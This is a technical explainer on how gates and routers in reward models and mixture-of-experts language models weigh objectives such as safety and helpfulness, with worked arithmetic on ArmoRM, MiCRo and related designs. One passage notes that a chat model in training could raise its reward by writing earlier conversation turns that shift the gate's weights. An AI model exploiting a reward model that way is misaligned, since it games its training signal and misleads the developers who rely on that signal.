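# Inspecting the gates and routers that decide which values a language model prioritizes

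## What gates and routers do, and what inspecting them means

Developers train large language models to be both helpful and safe, but these aims conflict on some requests. Many systems now contain a small component that takes in the request and computes how much each aim, or each part of the system, will count in the response. The component is a gate if it outputs a strength, such as a weight of 0.8 on safety. It is a router if it assigns the input to one or more of several sub-networks or models. The literature uses both words loosely, and routers are often called "gating networks".

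Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and why. Answer A lists the combinations and names the gases they give off. Answer B tells the user to keep cleaners apart and declines to go further. A reward model, a model trained on human preferences to score responses, gives A 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and gives B 0.2 and 0.9. If a gate puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, A wins by 0.78 to 0.34. With the weights swapped, B wins by 0.76 to 0.42. The four scores are the same in both cases, and A wins only when the weight on helpfulness is above about 0.46.

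These numbers are only an illustration, but *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a real gate of this kind, attached to an 8-billion-parameter reward model called ArmoRM. The researchers wanted safety to weigh heavily on prompts likely to draw unsafe answers and lightly on requests for help with mathematics. Since developers use reward models to train other models or to pick among their outputs, a badly set weight can affect far more than a single comparison.

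### From hidden state to routing weight

A language model represents each token as a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far about the token and its context. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. In a "dense" model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network at a given layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces that network with several parallel ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This design is attractive because it leaves most of the model's parameters unused on any one token, which saves computation. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) noted in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that all of the top ten models with disclosed architectures on the comparison site Artificial Analysis were MoE models.

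The router's arithmetic is short. It multiplies the hidden state h by a learned matrix W that has one row per expert:

r = W h

Each entry rⱼ is the router logit of expert j, a raw score with no fixed scale. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest logits (top-k selection) and discards the rest. A function called the softmax then turns the surviving logits into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute:

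gⱼ = exp(rⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ)

y = Σⱼ gⱼ fⱼ(h)

Here fⱼ is expert j's network, gⱼ is its routing weight, and both sums run over only the chosen experts. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) give this form in *What MoE Routing Controls*. With four experts, logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, the layer keeps the experts with logits 2 and 1 and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Some descriptions, such as *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), apply the softmax before selecting experts. The same two experts are selected, but their weights are now 0.64 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.12 belongs to experts that don't run. Anyone comparing routing weights across models therefore needs to know which order each model uses.

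Top-k selection also lets a small change in a logit cause a large change in the weights. In the example, an expert whose logit rises from 0.99 to 1.01 goes from a weight of zero to 0.27, and the expert it displaces drops to zero. In a gate that applies a softmax without selection, like the one in ArmoRM, small changes in the input produce small changes in the weights.

Routers make many of these choices for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each and uses four per layer, according to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), which makes 96 expert selections per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which researchers often use for routing studies, has 48 layers and uses eight of 128 experts in each, for 384 selections per token. Some models also have shared experts that process every token regardless of the router's output, so a record of routing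 doesn't include their work.

Without correction during training, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then improve faster and attract still more tokens while the others stay undertrained. Developers usually counter this with load balancing, an extra term in the training loss that grows when the experts receive uneven shares of the tokens. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* that this penalty introduces some redundancy among experts. It also makes routing harder to interpret, because a token may go to an expert partly because training penalized uneven loads, and a label for the expert's specialty will miss this.

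### Where these components sit

Gates and routers that can shift a system's priorities appear in four places. One is the reward model, where a gate uses a representation of the prompt to set how much each score counts toward the total, and so affects which response scores highest. *Pragma-VL* (2026) applies the idea to models that handle images as well as text, with a reward model that balances helpfulness against safety according to the query.

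A second location is a bank of adapters, small sets of added weights that each change a frozen model's behavior, for example toward one value. The router uses the prompt or a hidden state to select which adapters act on the model and in what proportions. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) describes a similar design in which a gate sets the coefficients for merging experts trained on separate objectives. It makes the coefficients depend on the prompt for a reason similar to the one behind ArmoRM, which is that risky prompts need more weight on harmlessness, while safe prompts allow more weight on helpfulness. It also argues that separate gates at different layers can reach combinations of rewards that a single gate with one set of coefficients for the whole network cannot.

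A steering vector is a direction that developers add to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, to push its behavior one way, such as toward refusal. Athmaram and colleagues cite earlier findings that steering often works for some behaviors and inputs but fails for others, which is a good reason not to apply it everywhere. A gate uses the prompt or the model's current activations to control whether the vector acts and how strongly.

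Finally, the routers in the layers of MoE language models each take in one token's hidden state, and their output affects which expert networks process that token. Unlike scores that a gate's designers have named "safety" and "helpfulness", accurately or not, these experts have no assigned purpose. Expert 17 in layer 12, for example, has only a number, so any description of it has to come from later investigation.

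### Three levels of inspection

Inspecting a gate or router can mean reading its decision, attributing the decision to features of the input, or testing an explanation by intervention. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

Reading a router's outputs is the easiest way to inspect it. *MoEXViz* (2026), a visualization tool, attaches hooks (pieces of code that copy values while the model runs) to each router and logs the chosen experts, their weights and the full set of scores before selection. Which record to keep depends on the purpose. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) uses the pre-selection scores, or logits, to detect what kind of reasoning a model is doing, because they include experts that narrowly missed selection. To find out which experts took part in the computation, it uses a yes-or-no record of selection. Both records are accurate, but they don't explain why the router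 produced those scores or selections.

Attribution takes up that question, and linear routers make part of it simple. Suppose the logit of some expert depends on two features of the hidden state. Feature a is active when the text names a hazardous substance, and feature b is active when it looks like schoolwork:

logit = 2a − b

On a prompt where a = 1.5 and b = 1.0, the substance contributes +3.0 and the schoolwork contributes −1.0, so the logit is 2.0. For any linear score, if the hidden state is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the parts' scores. Ye and colleagues use this property to divide each hidden state into a component that can affect the router's scores and a remainder that the router's matrix multiplies to exactly zero. It follows from algebra that the remainder cannot affect expert selection at that layer.

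The split does not establish that the hazardous substance caused the expert's selection. First, the split depends on the choice of features. If we define u = a + b and v = b, the same logit becomes 2u − 3v, which on this prompt is 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0. This split is just as exact but assigns credit quite differently. Second, selection also depends on the other experts' logits. If the router picks one expert and the best competitor has a logit of −2, removing the entire +3.0 leaves −1.0, and the same expert still wins. Third, a user cannot change a alone, because deleting the substance's name from the prompt may also alter how much the text looks like schoolwork. Even a change of expert may have little effect on what the model writes. When Athmaram and colleagues forced tokens onto the experts that religious words typically use, the probability of religious words rose to about seven times its level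 under a random choice of experts, yet the generated text hardly changed.

An analyst also can't split the output of many reward-model gates exactly into contributions from each input feature, because these gates are small multi-layer networks (ArmoRM's has three hidden layers) in which the features interact. The analyst can still estimate each feature's share, but has to choose an approximation.

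Intervention means changing something on purpose and comparing the results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals to explain why claims about interventions need their own evidence. For example, if activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer produces it. If replacing those activations makes the model refuse more often, they can say that the replacement has this effect under the tested conditions. That result still does not show that the effect would hold against new kinds of attack, or that the replacement would have changed the outcome for a particular past prompt.

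The gap between levels matters in practice for routers. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) compared statistics that engineers use to judge an expert's importance, such as how often it is active, with the damage caused by removing experts at individual tokens. In three MoE language models, no statistic reliably predicted the damage.

### Probes, features, ablation and patching

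Four techniques recur in this work. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "harmful request", from a model's internal activity. High accuracy shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but it does not show whether the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to represent an activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set, and to reconstruct the activation from them. Its training balances accurate reconstruction against using few directions. Each direction is an SAE feature, and people or language models label it by looking at texts that activate it. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that nothing guarantees the set will contain the concept an investigator is looking for, so failing to find an "honesty"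 feature does not show that the model lacks the concept.

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures what changes. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the test sentence was "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", and the model gave "brain" a 15.6% chance of coming next. Disabling one expert cut that to 3.9%.

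Activation patching runs a model on two inputs and copies a component's activity from one run into the other. Cirillo and colleagues took the activity of one early module in a sound classifier during a vacuum-cleaner recording and inserted it while the model processed a recording of rain. The model's output switched to "vacuum cleaner". Patching usually gives a more specific result than ablation, because the component really produces the inserted activity on another input, whereas setting the activity to zero may give the rest of the network a value it has never received.

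### Values and topics

A topic is what a text is about, such as medicine or cooking. A value is a standard for judging a response, such as honesty or safety. Topics and values vary independently. For example, asking how to spell "ibuprofen" is a medical question that raises no safety issue, while asking how long cooked rice keeps is a cooking question that does.

In training data, dangerous requests cluster in certain subjects, so a gate that responded only to chemistry vocabulary would still put a high weight on safety for many prompts where safety matters. Its weights would look sensible on a test set with the same clustering. The mistake would show up on harmless chemistry homework, or on a dangerous request worded in cooking terms.

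Routers can learn to sort prompts by topic. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model whose experts had no labels. For a question about resting crushed garlic before cooking, the router gave a weight of 0.877 to an expert that mostly received cooking prompts. For a condo owner's legal dispute with neighbors, it gave 0.989 to an expert for professional questions. The researchers checked the experts against four subject categories, so the test was unlikely to reveal an expert that specialized in a value. But the pattern is consistent with a limitation described in the group's follow-up, *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), which is that routing weights show which prompts an expert receives but not how it judges the responses.

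Another reason for caution is that a gate whose only input is the prompt cannot detect whether the response is honest. At most, it can detect that the prompt is of a kind for which honesty tends to matter.

Wording can also mislead probes, even those that carry some real information about harm. XSTest is a test set that includes harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes trained to detect malicious requests wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these harmless prompts, and concluded that the probes had learned trigger words and the form of instructions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reported probes that separated safe from unsafe XSTest prompts clearly better than any classifier that used only the text's words or length, so they had picked up something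 beyond vocabulary. That advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a set with prompts by other authors, where the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of benign requests that merely sound dangerous.

Any gate named after a value could likewise be tracking a topic instead, and matched prompts are the most direct way to check. One pair keeps the topic fixed by asking the question about mixing cleaners twice, once with the user adding that they want to hurt a neighbor. A gate that tracks safety should give the two prompts different weights, while one that tracks chemistry will treat them nearly alike. A second pair keeps the danger fixed and changes the subject, and the weight on safety should then stay about the same.

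## Reward models that weigh named objectives

ArmoRM's gate weighs 19 named scores, such as "honesty" and "verbosity". Later reward models with named weights largely follow this design. Interpreting the gate requires some understanding of those scores, and so of how a reward model scores a response.

### Learning scores from comparisons

To train a chat model on human preferences, developers typically show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit a reward model to these choices, then train the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model returns a numerical score r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. Annotators supply only choices, so fitting the reward model requires a rule that relates scores to choices.

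The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, writes the probability that annotators prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ as

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) = exp(r⁺) / (exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻))

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the two scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

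L = −log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻)

P depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the model scores the preferred response 3 points higher, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If it scores the rejected response 3 points higher, the loss is 3.05.

Wang and colleagues point out that when a label records only which of two responses was preferred, a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. A reward model trained on these labels also gives a score without reasons. If the score partly rewards length, a chat model trained on it will pad its answers, and developers can't tell why from the score alone. The researchers wanted a score that splits into parts, so that a developer who saw 60% of it coming from length and 40% from helpfulness could notice the problem and reduce the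 weight on length.

### ArmoRM's 19 scores

They began with eight datasets in which raters had graded each response separately on named qualities, which gave them 19 objectives. HelpSteer covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and UltraFeedback covers instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and an overall score. Five more objectives concern code, and three are general quality scores. Only one, a true-or-false label from the BeaverTails dataset, has safety in its name.

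HelpSteer's grades run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10, so the researchers rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. Each response had only some of the 19 ratings, and training ignored the missing ones. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in a blog post about the model that they kept the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback helpfulness objectives separate because 200 human annotators in the United States had rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 had labeled UltraFeedback under different instructions.

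The backbone, the large network that reads the text, is a Llama-3 model that had already gone through Bradley-Terry training. Wang and colleagues froze it, leaving its parameters as they were, and took the final layer's hidden state h(x, y) at the last token of the response. On top of this they put one linear head per objective:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · h(x, y), for i = 1, …, 19

Training picks wᵢ to minimize the squared difference between rᵢ and the rating. Each head is in effect a linear probe that predicts the rating. Because the backbone never changes, the researchers could save its hidden states once and fit the heads on an ordinary CPU.

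Anyone with rated data can check a head by comparing its predictions with the ratings. The model card, RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, does this for one answer to a request for synonyms of "beautiful". HelpSteer's raters gave the answer 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 on their five qualities, and the heads predicted about 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. This is only one example, but it is the right kind of comparison. The gate can't be checked this way, because no dataset records the correct weight on safety for a prompt.

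Most of the 19 scores turned out to rise with verbosity, and any average of them with positive weights would inherit a preference for long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity

Each λᵢ is chosen so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. If λ is 0.4 for helpfulness, a long answer with helpfulness 0.8 and verbosity 0.9 drops to 0.44 (0.8 − 0.4 × 0.9), while a short one with helpfulness 0.7 and verbosity 0.3 drops to 0.58 and now ranks higher. The correction holds on average over one dataset, so the corrected score could still favor longer answers on some kinds of prompt and shorter answers on others.

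### The gate and its training

The gate reads h(x), the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The backbone processes text from left to right, so this state cannot depend on the response, and the model has to compute it anyway on the way to h(x, y). The gate is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) whose three hidden layers have 1,024 units each and use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Its 19 output logits go through a softmax, and the final score is a weighted sum:

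g(x) = softmax(MLP(h(x)))

R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) rᵢ′(x, y)

For this stage the researchers froze the heads as well and trained only the gate, on ten datasets of preference pairs. The loss is Bradley-Terry with one extra learned number, β, which multiplies the gap:

L = −log σ(β(R⁺ − R⁻)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

β starts at 100. Averages of scores that lie roughly between 0 and 1 differ by small amounts, and without β a gap of 0.05 would mean a preference probability of only 51%. With β at 100 it means 99%.

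Nothing in this loss specifies how much safety ought to count on a given prompt. The derivative shows what the weights respond to instead:

∂L/∂gᵢ = −β (1 − P)(rᵢ′⁺ − rᵢ′⁻)

Here P is the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice. An objective's gap is the chosen response's score on it minus the rejected response's score. Because the weights have a fixed total, training raises an objective's weight only if its gap is larger than the current weighted average of the gaps. A high weight on safety therefore means that the safety head's score helped predict annotators' choices on similar prompts. Safety will often be important for those prompts, but it doesn't have to be.

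In the synonyms example on the RLHFlow model card, the largest coefficient, 0.199, belongs to code complexity, although the prompt contains no code. The next largest in magnitude are verbosity at −0.109 and instruction following at 0.079. The verbosity coefficient is negative because the length correction subtracts Σᵢ λᵢ gᵢ from verbosity's gate weight. The correction doesn't change the other coefficients, so the 0.199 comes directly from the gate. The gate may favor code complexity because that head, applied to ordinary prose, picks up some quality that annotators like, though the label doesn't indicate which one.

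Wang and colleagues report that ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. On the safety questions, ArmoRM scored 92.2, up from the Bradley-Terry model's 87.8. But the two models differ in both their heads and the gate, and the paper doesn't test fixed weights in place of the gate, so the gate may account for little of the gain.

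Results from a related model give some reason to suspect this. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, put a similar gate over five attribute scores, but they call it "not a necessary component" and also report results without it. Without the gate, the score on hard chat questions fell from 88.2 to 86.4 and the safety score from 91.1 to 90.9, ordinary chat stayed at 95.5, and reasoning rose from 97.0 to 97.6. Even the largest drop, 1.8 points, is hard to interpret because the gate's training data overlapped with the benchmark's test questions.

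### Where the verdict flips

Accuracy on a benchmark is an average, and a gate can still decide a particular comparison, like the one about household cleaners. Suppose now that a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. A refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, and a compliant answer scores 0.8 and 0.1. If these are the only two objectives and s is the weight on safety, then

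R(refusal) = 0.2(1 − s) + 0.9s = 0.2 + 0.7s

R(compliant) = 0.8(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.8 − 0.7s

The two scores are equal when 1.4s = 0.6, which gives s ≈ 0.43. At s = 0.40, the compliant answer scores 0.52 and the refusal 0.48. At s = 0.45, the refusal scores 0.515 and the compliant answer 0.485. With β at 100, increasing the weight s from 0.40 to 0.45 raises the model's probability that annotators prefer the refusal from about 2% to 95%.

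For any pair that trades one objective against the other, the flip point is

s* = Δₕ / (Δₕ + Δₛ)

where Δₕ is the compliant answer's lead in helpfulness and Δₛ is the refusal's lead in safety. In the example this is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8). If the compliant answer were more careful, say by recommending a locksmith and describing only what the owner can do without tools, its safety score might be 0.6. Δₛ would shrink to 0.3 and the flip point would rise to 0.67. A safety weight of 0.5 selects the refusal in the first case and the compliant answer in the second, so the weight does not settle the verdict without the scores.

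### Tracing a weight back to the prompt

When a gate puts 0.45 on safety, an auditor will want to know which part of the prompt is responsible. Gradients are the cheapest tool. They measure how much an output would change for a very small change in an input, and the softmax gives them a particular form. If zⱼ is the logit of objective j, then

∂gᵢ/∂zᵢ = gᵢ(1 − gᵢ)

∂gᵢ/∂zⱼ = −gᵢ gⱼ, for j ≠ i

The minus sign means that raising one logit lowers every other weight, and the changes across all the weights add up to zero. In the locked-car example, where s = 0.40, the derivative of the safety weight with respect to its own logit is 0.24, so raising that logit by about 0.12 is enough to move the weight past the flip point.

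This coupling can mislead an auditor. If safety, helpfulness and code style have logits of 1, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. If the user then pastes code into the prompt and the code-style logit rises to 2, the weights become 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. In an attribution of the safety weight, the code would appear to have halved it, although the safety logit did not change. If the two car answers tie on code style, their ranking would not change either, because the refusal scores higher whenever the safety weight is more than 0.75 times the helpfulness weight, and the two weights are equal before and after.

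It is therefore better to attribute the logarithm of the ratio of two weights. By the softmax formula, this is just the difference of their logits, and a third objective cannot disturb it:

log(gᵢ / gⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

The chain rule carries the gradient from the logits back through the gate's hidden layers and the backbone to each token of the prompt. A ReLU network is linear within any region where the same units are active, so the gradient with respect to h(x) is exact for small changes but can jump when a unit switches on or off.

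Gradients also understate a feature's influence when a weight is near its maximum. For example, a gate with two objectives might have a safety weight of σ(4a + 2b), where a is 1 if the prompt names a hazardous substance and b is 1 if it asks for quantities. The weight is 0.5 with neither feature present and 0.998 with both, so together the features raise it by almost 0.5. Yet when both are present, the gradients are only 0.010 for a and 0.005 for b, because the softmax is nearly flat there.

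Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up gradients along a path. The analyst picks a baseline input u⁰, moves in a straight line from it to the actual input u, and gives feature i the share

IGᵢ = (uᵢ − uᵢ⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂uᵢ(u⁰ + t(u − u⁰)) dt

In the example, with a baseline where a and b are 0, the substance gets 0.33 and the request for quantities gets 0.17. The shares always sum to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline, which is 0.50 here. However, the shares depend on the choice of baseline, so an empty prompt and a harmless question about cars will generally produce different ones. The points between a baseline and a real prompt also don't correspond to any text a user could write.

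Editing the prompt avoids such artificial inputs. One can add "It's my own car and the keys are inside", run the backbone and the gate again, and record the change in the log-ratio of safety to helpfulness. This requires no response, so testing thousands of edits takes little compute. The added sentence states ownership, but it also makes the prompt longer and more personal. A control sentence of similar length and tone, such as "It's a blue car and I bought it in May", would help separate these effects. It makes sense to use gradients to find candidate words and edits to test them.

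No published work, including the original paper, appears to have traced the weights ArmoRM's gate assigns to features of prompts. *reward-lens*, a software toolkit for analyzing reward models (Nadaf, 2026), leaves the gate out by default, replacing ArmoRM's weighted sum with a plain average of the 19 heads. The model's parameters are public and its code prints the gate's output, so researchers have the access they need for this analysis.

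### What a named weight leaves open

Even a perfect attribution would explain only a head's score, and the head's label may overstate what that score measures. Several of ArmoRM's objectives overlap. It has two scores for helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues consider HelpSteer's correctness quite similar to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. If two heads gave identical scores, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 would produce the same results as 0.1 and 0.3, and training would not favor either split. An auditor who looked at only one of the two weights could conclude that helpfulness had tripled in importance when nothing had changed. Qualities with quite different names may also overlap. For four qualities in ArmoRM, Nadaf found directions with cosine similarities between 0.34 and 0.95, where 1 means the same direction.

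Ranking objectives by weight can also put them in the wrong order of influence. Every rating runs from 0 to 1, but the heads' scores for typical responses can vary widely on one objective and only slightly on another. A weight of 0.1 on an objective where two responses differ by 0.8 moves the total by 0.08, twice as much as a weight of 0.4 on an objective where they differ by 0.1.

A head also learns whatever in the hidden state predicts the ratings. The "honesty" head predicts GPT-4's grades for honesty, including any biases in GPT-4's grading. The researchers noticed one such side effect, the strong correlation with verbosity, and could correct for it. *SAFER* (2025) finds features without naming them in advance. It trains a sparse autoencoder on a reward model's activations, ranks the features by how differently they respond to preferred and rejected answers, and then has GPT-4o rate each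 top feature's relevance to safety. GPT-4o's ratings never differed from those of human annotators by more than two points. But these features concern how the model judges responses, so explaining a gate would require a similar analysis of h(x).

The gate's weights also don't depend on the response. If a user asks for a weekend project, the gate might reasonably put 0.05 on safety and 0.95 on helpfulness. Suppose one response describes an exciting but dangerous experiment and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while another describes a birdhouse and scores 0.8 and 1.0. The dangerous response wins by 0.86 to 0.81. The safety head detected the danger, but its score had little effect because the gate had already set the safety weight to 0.05.

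This restriction prevents a chat model in training from raising its reward by writing text that shifts the weights in its favor, because the same weights apply to both responses to a prompt. The protection is only partial in longer conversations, where the prompt includes earlier turns that the chat model wrote.

### How later reward models use the design

Dorka's Quantile Reward Model keeps nearly all of ArmoRM, including the 19 attributes, the verbosity penalties and a gate that takes only the prompt as input. But each head estimates 19 quantiles of an attribute's score, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, instead of a single value, to represent disagreement among raters. The gate averages the attributes' values at each quantile. On RewardBench without its fifth category, the model scores 91.2 overall, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, but its safety score is lower, at 91.1 compared with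 92.2.

The averaging hides conflicts between attributes, just as it does in ArmoRM. Suppose a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two attributes have equal weights. Every quantile of the combined reward is then 0.5, so the response looks as if it is certain to be of middling quality. Disagreement about a single attribute can still show in the combined reward.

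Lou and colleagues also predict distributions, with a mean and a spread for each of five attributes. They used a gate in one version of their model and fixed weights in the other, and left the gate out when they trained chat models. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a study of language bias in automated evaluators, uses the same model and treats disagreement among its five attribute scores as a sign of uncertainty. Such disagreement need not mean that the model is unsure, because a short, correct answer should score high on correctness and low on verbosity.

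Other researchers use ArmoRM's scores without its gate. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixes pairs of the 19 objectives in fixed proportions that the researchers set, trains a small chat model on the result, and tests it on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. Fixed weights suit this experiment better because the researchers need to know exactly which preferences they trained on.

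Researchers still test ArmoRM. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) includes it in a study of social bias, where it is the only model that predicts a set of named objectives and combines them with a gate. The other models the paper describes include one with 70 billion parameters and one from the Skywork series, whose makers removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench.

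## Reward models whose experts are learned without labels

ArmoRM's scores have names, such as honesty and verbosity, because people or GPT-4 had already rated responses for those qualities. Other researchers keep the gate and the scoring heads but train both on ordinary preference pairs. The heads, usually called experts in these models, start out interchangeable. Training may give them distinct roles, which researchers then have to identify.

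### Why designers give up the names

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for learning experts without labels for individual qualities. First, rating a response on several qualities takes more work than picking a favorite, so existing datasets cover only a handful of qualities and often use a language model as the rater. Second, preferences vary between people and, for the same person, between occasions, so a fixed list of qualities is unlikely to capture them all.

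A single score handles disagreement badly. Suppose half of all users prefer a short answer to a long one with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. A single Bradley-Terry model can do no better than predict 50% for everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.69. A model given each user's group as input could reach an average loss of 0.33. Shen and colleagues prove that a single model always has some extra loss of this kind when groups differ, with a lower bound that grows as the groups' preferences move apart.

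However, the proof compares the single model with a predictor that is given the user's group, and a router that receives only the prompt usually lacks that information. If nothing in the prompt indicates the group, two experts with weights of 0.5 predict 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the loss is 0.69 again. For this kind of disagreement, extra experts help only if the prompt or added context indicates something about what the user wants.

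### MiCRo's mixture loss

MiCRo puts K linear heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model and adds a small router that turns the prompt into K weights. Its loss on one preference pair is

L = −log Σₖ gₖ(x) pₖ, where pₖ = σ(rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻)

Each expert makes its own prediction pₖ, and the router's weights average the predictions. ArmoRM averages the scores first and then makes one prediction. The difference matters for training, as the derivative with respect to one expert's score gap shows:

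∂L/∂(rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻) = −(gₖ pₖ / Σⱼ gⱼ pⱼ)(1 − pₖ)

The first factor is the share of the combined prediction that came from expert k. Suppose two experts have equal weights and assign the annotator's choice probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01. The loss pushes the first expert's gap upward with a strength of 0.099 and the second's with a strength of 0.011. If the model averaged the experts' scores before computing a probability, both strengths would be 0.38. The mixture loss changes an expert that strongly disagrees with a label only slightly, so that expert can still fit other annotators' choices.

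Shen and colleagues tested this on RPR ("reasonable preference reversal"). *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced the dataset, which GPT-4 Turbo generated. Each prompt has two responses and two criteria, and the better response depends on the criterion. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is nutritional facts and history, and the other is the effect on the food industry. Without the criterion, the models in the 2024 study picked the right response about half the time.

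Ten MiCRo heads trained on RPR pairs fell into two groups, although no head had an assigned attribute. One head scored 95% on scientific rigor and 96% on factual accuracy but 33% on creativity, while another scored 90% on creativity and 21% on rigor. The mixture loss can evidently separate opposing standards when the data contain them.

To tell the router what a user wants, MiCRo has a second stage that adds the criterion to the prompt and retrains only the router, with a method called Hedge. For each example, Hedge computes target weights

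wₖ ∝ gₖ exp(−Lₖ / τ)

where Lₖ = −log pₖ is expert k's own loss and τ is a small constant. With τ = 0.001, one of the values the researchers used, a loss that is lower by just 0.01 multiplies an expert's target weight by about 22,000 relative to its competitor. The target therefore goes almost entirely to the best expert for that example, and the router learns to predict it from the text. With 50 examples per attribute, MiCRo reached 82.2% on nine RPR attributes, compared with 65.9% for a single head. Using the best head for each attribute would have given 92.1%, so the router captured much of what the heads offered, but not all of it.

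### Three terms that pull experts apart

MiCRo's loss has a second term that pushes the routing weights toward equality, to keep one expert from dominating. As a result, the router's output is about the same for every prompt, which makes it nearly useless for inspection. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ArmoRM) tested whether the architecture or the training objective caused this. They kept the architecture, the backbone, the data and the mixture loss, but replaced MiCRo's extra term with three others, and called the result a sparse MoE.

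The first term rewards sparsity. It is the average entropy of the routing weights, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

L_sparse = mean over prompts of H(g(x)) / log K, where H(g) = −Σₖ gₖ log gₖ

The entropy is 1 when all experts have equal weights and 0 when one expert has all the weight. For a question about how many electrons an atomic shell can hold, the trained router gave three of its five experts weights of 0.967, 0.025 and 0.007, which gives an entropy of about 0.10. Without the entropy term, every expert tends to contribute to every judgment, and none specializes in particular prompts.

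A router could satisfy the sparsity term by sending everything to one expert. The second term prevents this by rewarding high entropy in ḡ, the average of the weights over a batch of prompts:

L_balance = −H(ḡ) / log K

Together the two terms ask for confident choices on each prompt and an even spread across prompts.

Even then, the experts could be near copies of each other. The third term compares their score gaps Δₖ = rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻ over a batch and penalizes correlation:

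L_diverse = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} corr(Δᵢ, Δⱼ)²

Because the correlation is squared, an expert that always reverses another's output is penalized as much as one that copies it. The full objective adds the three terms to the mixture loss, with coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0 in most experiments.

### Recovering topics from Reddit votes

Wang and colleagues first tested their method on the Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) dataset because they needed data with a known structure. Each example is a Reddit post that asks a question, with two comments that answer it. The preferred comment has the higher score even though it appeared later, when fewer readers were likely to see it. Wang and colleagues took posts from 16 forums, sorted the forums into academic, professional, cooking and fiction, and trained five experts without using these categories as labels.

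They then labeled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts on which it received the highest weights. An expert's purity is the share of its top 50 test prompts that fall in its labeled category. Its specialization is its accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all experts on the same category. The ordinary MoE in the comparison uses the mixture loss with no extra terms.

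| | Single head | Ordinary MoE | MiCRo | Sparse MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing entropy | – | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Expert purity | – | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Specialization (points) | – | −0.43 | 0.24 | 5.56 |
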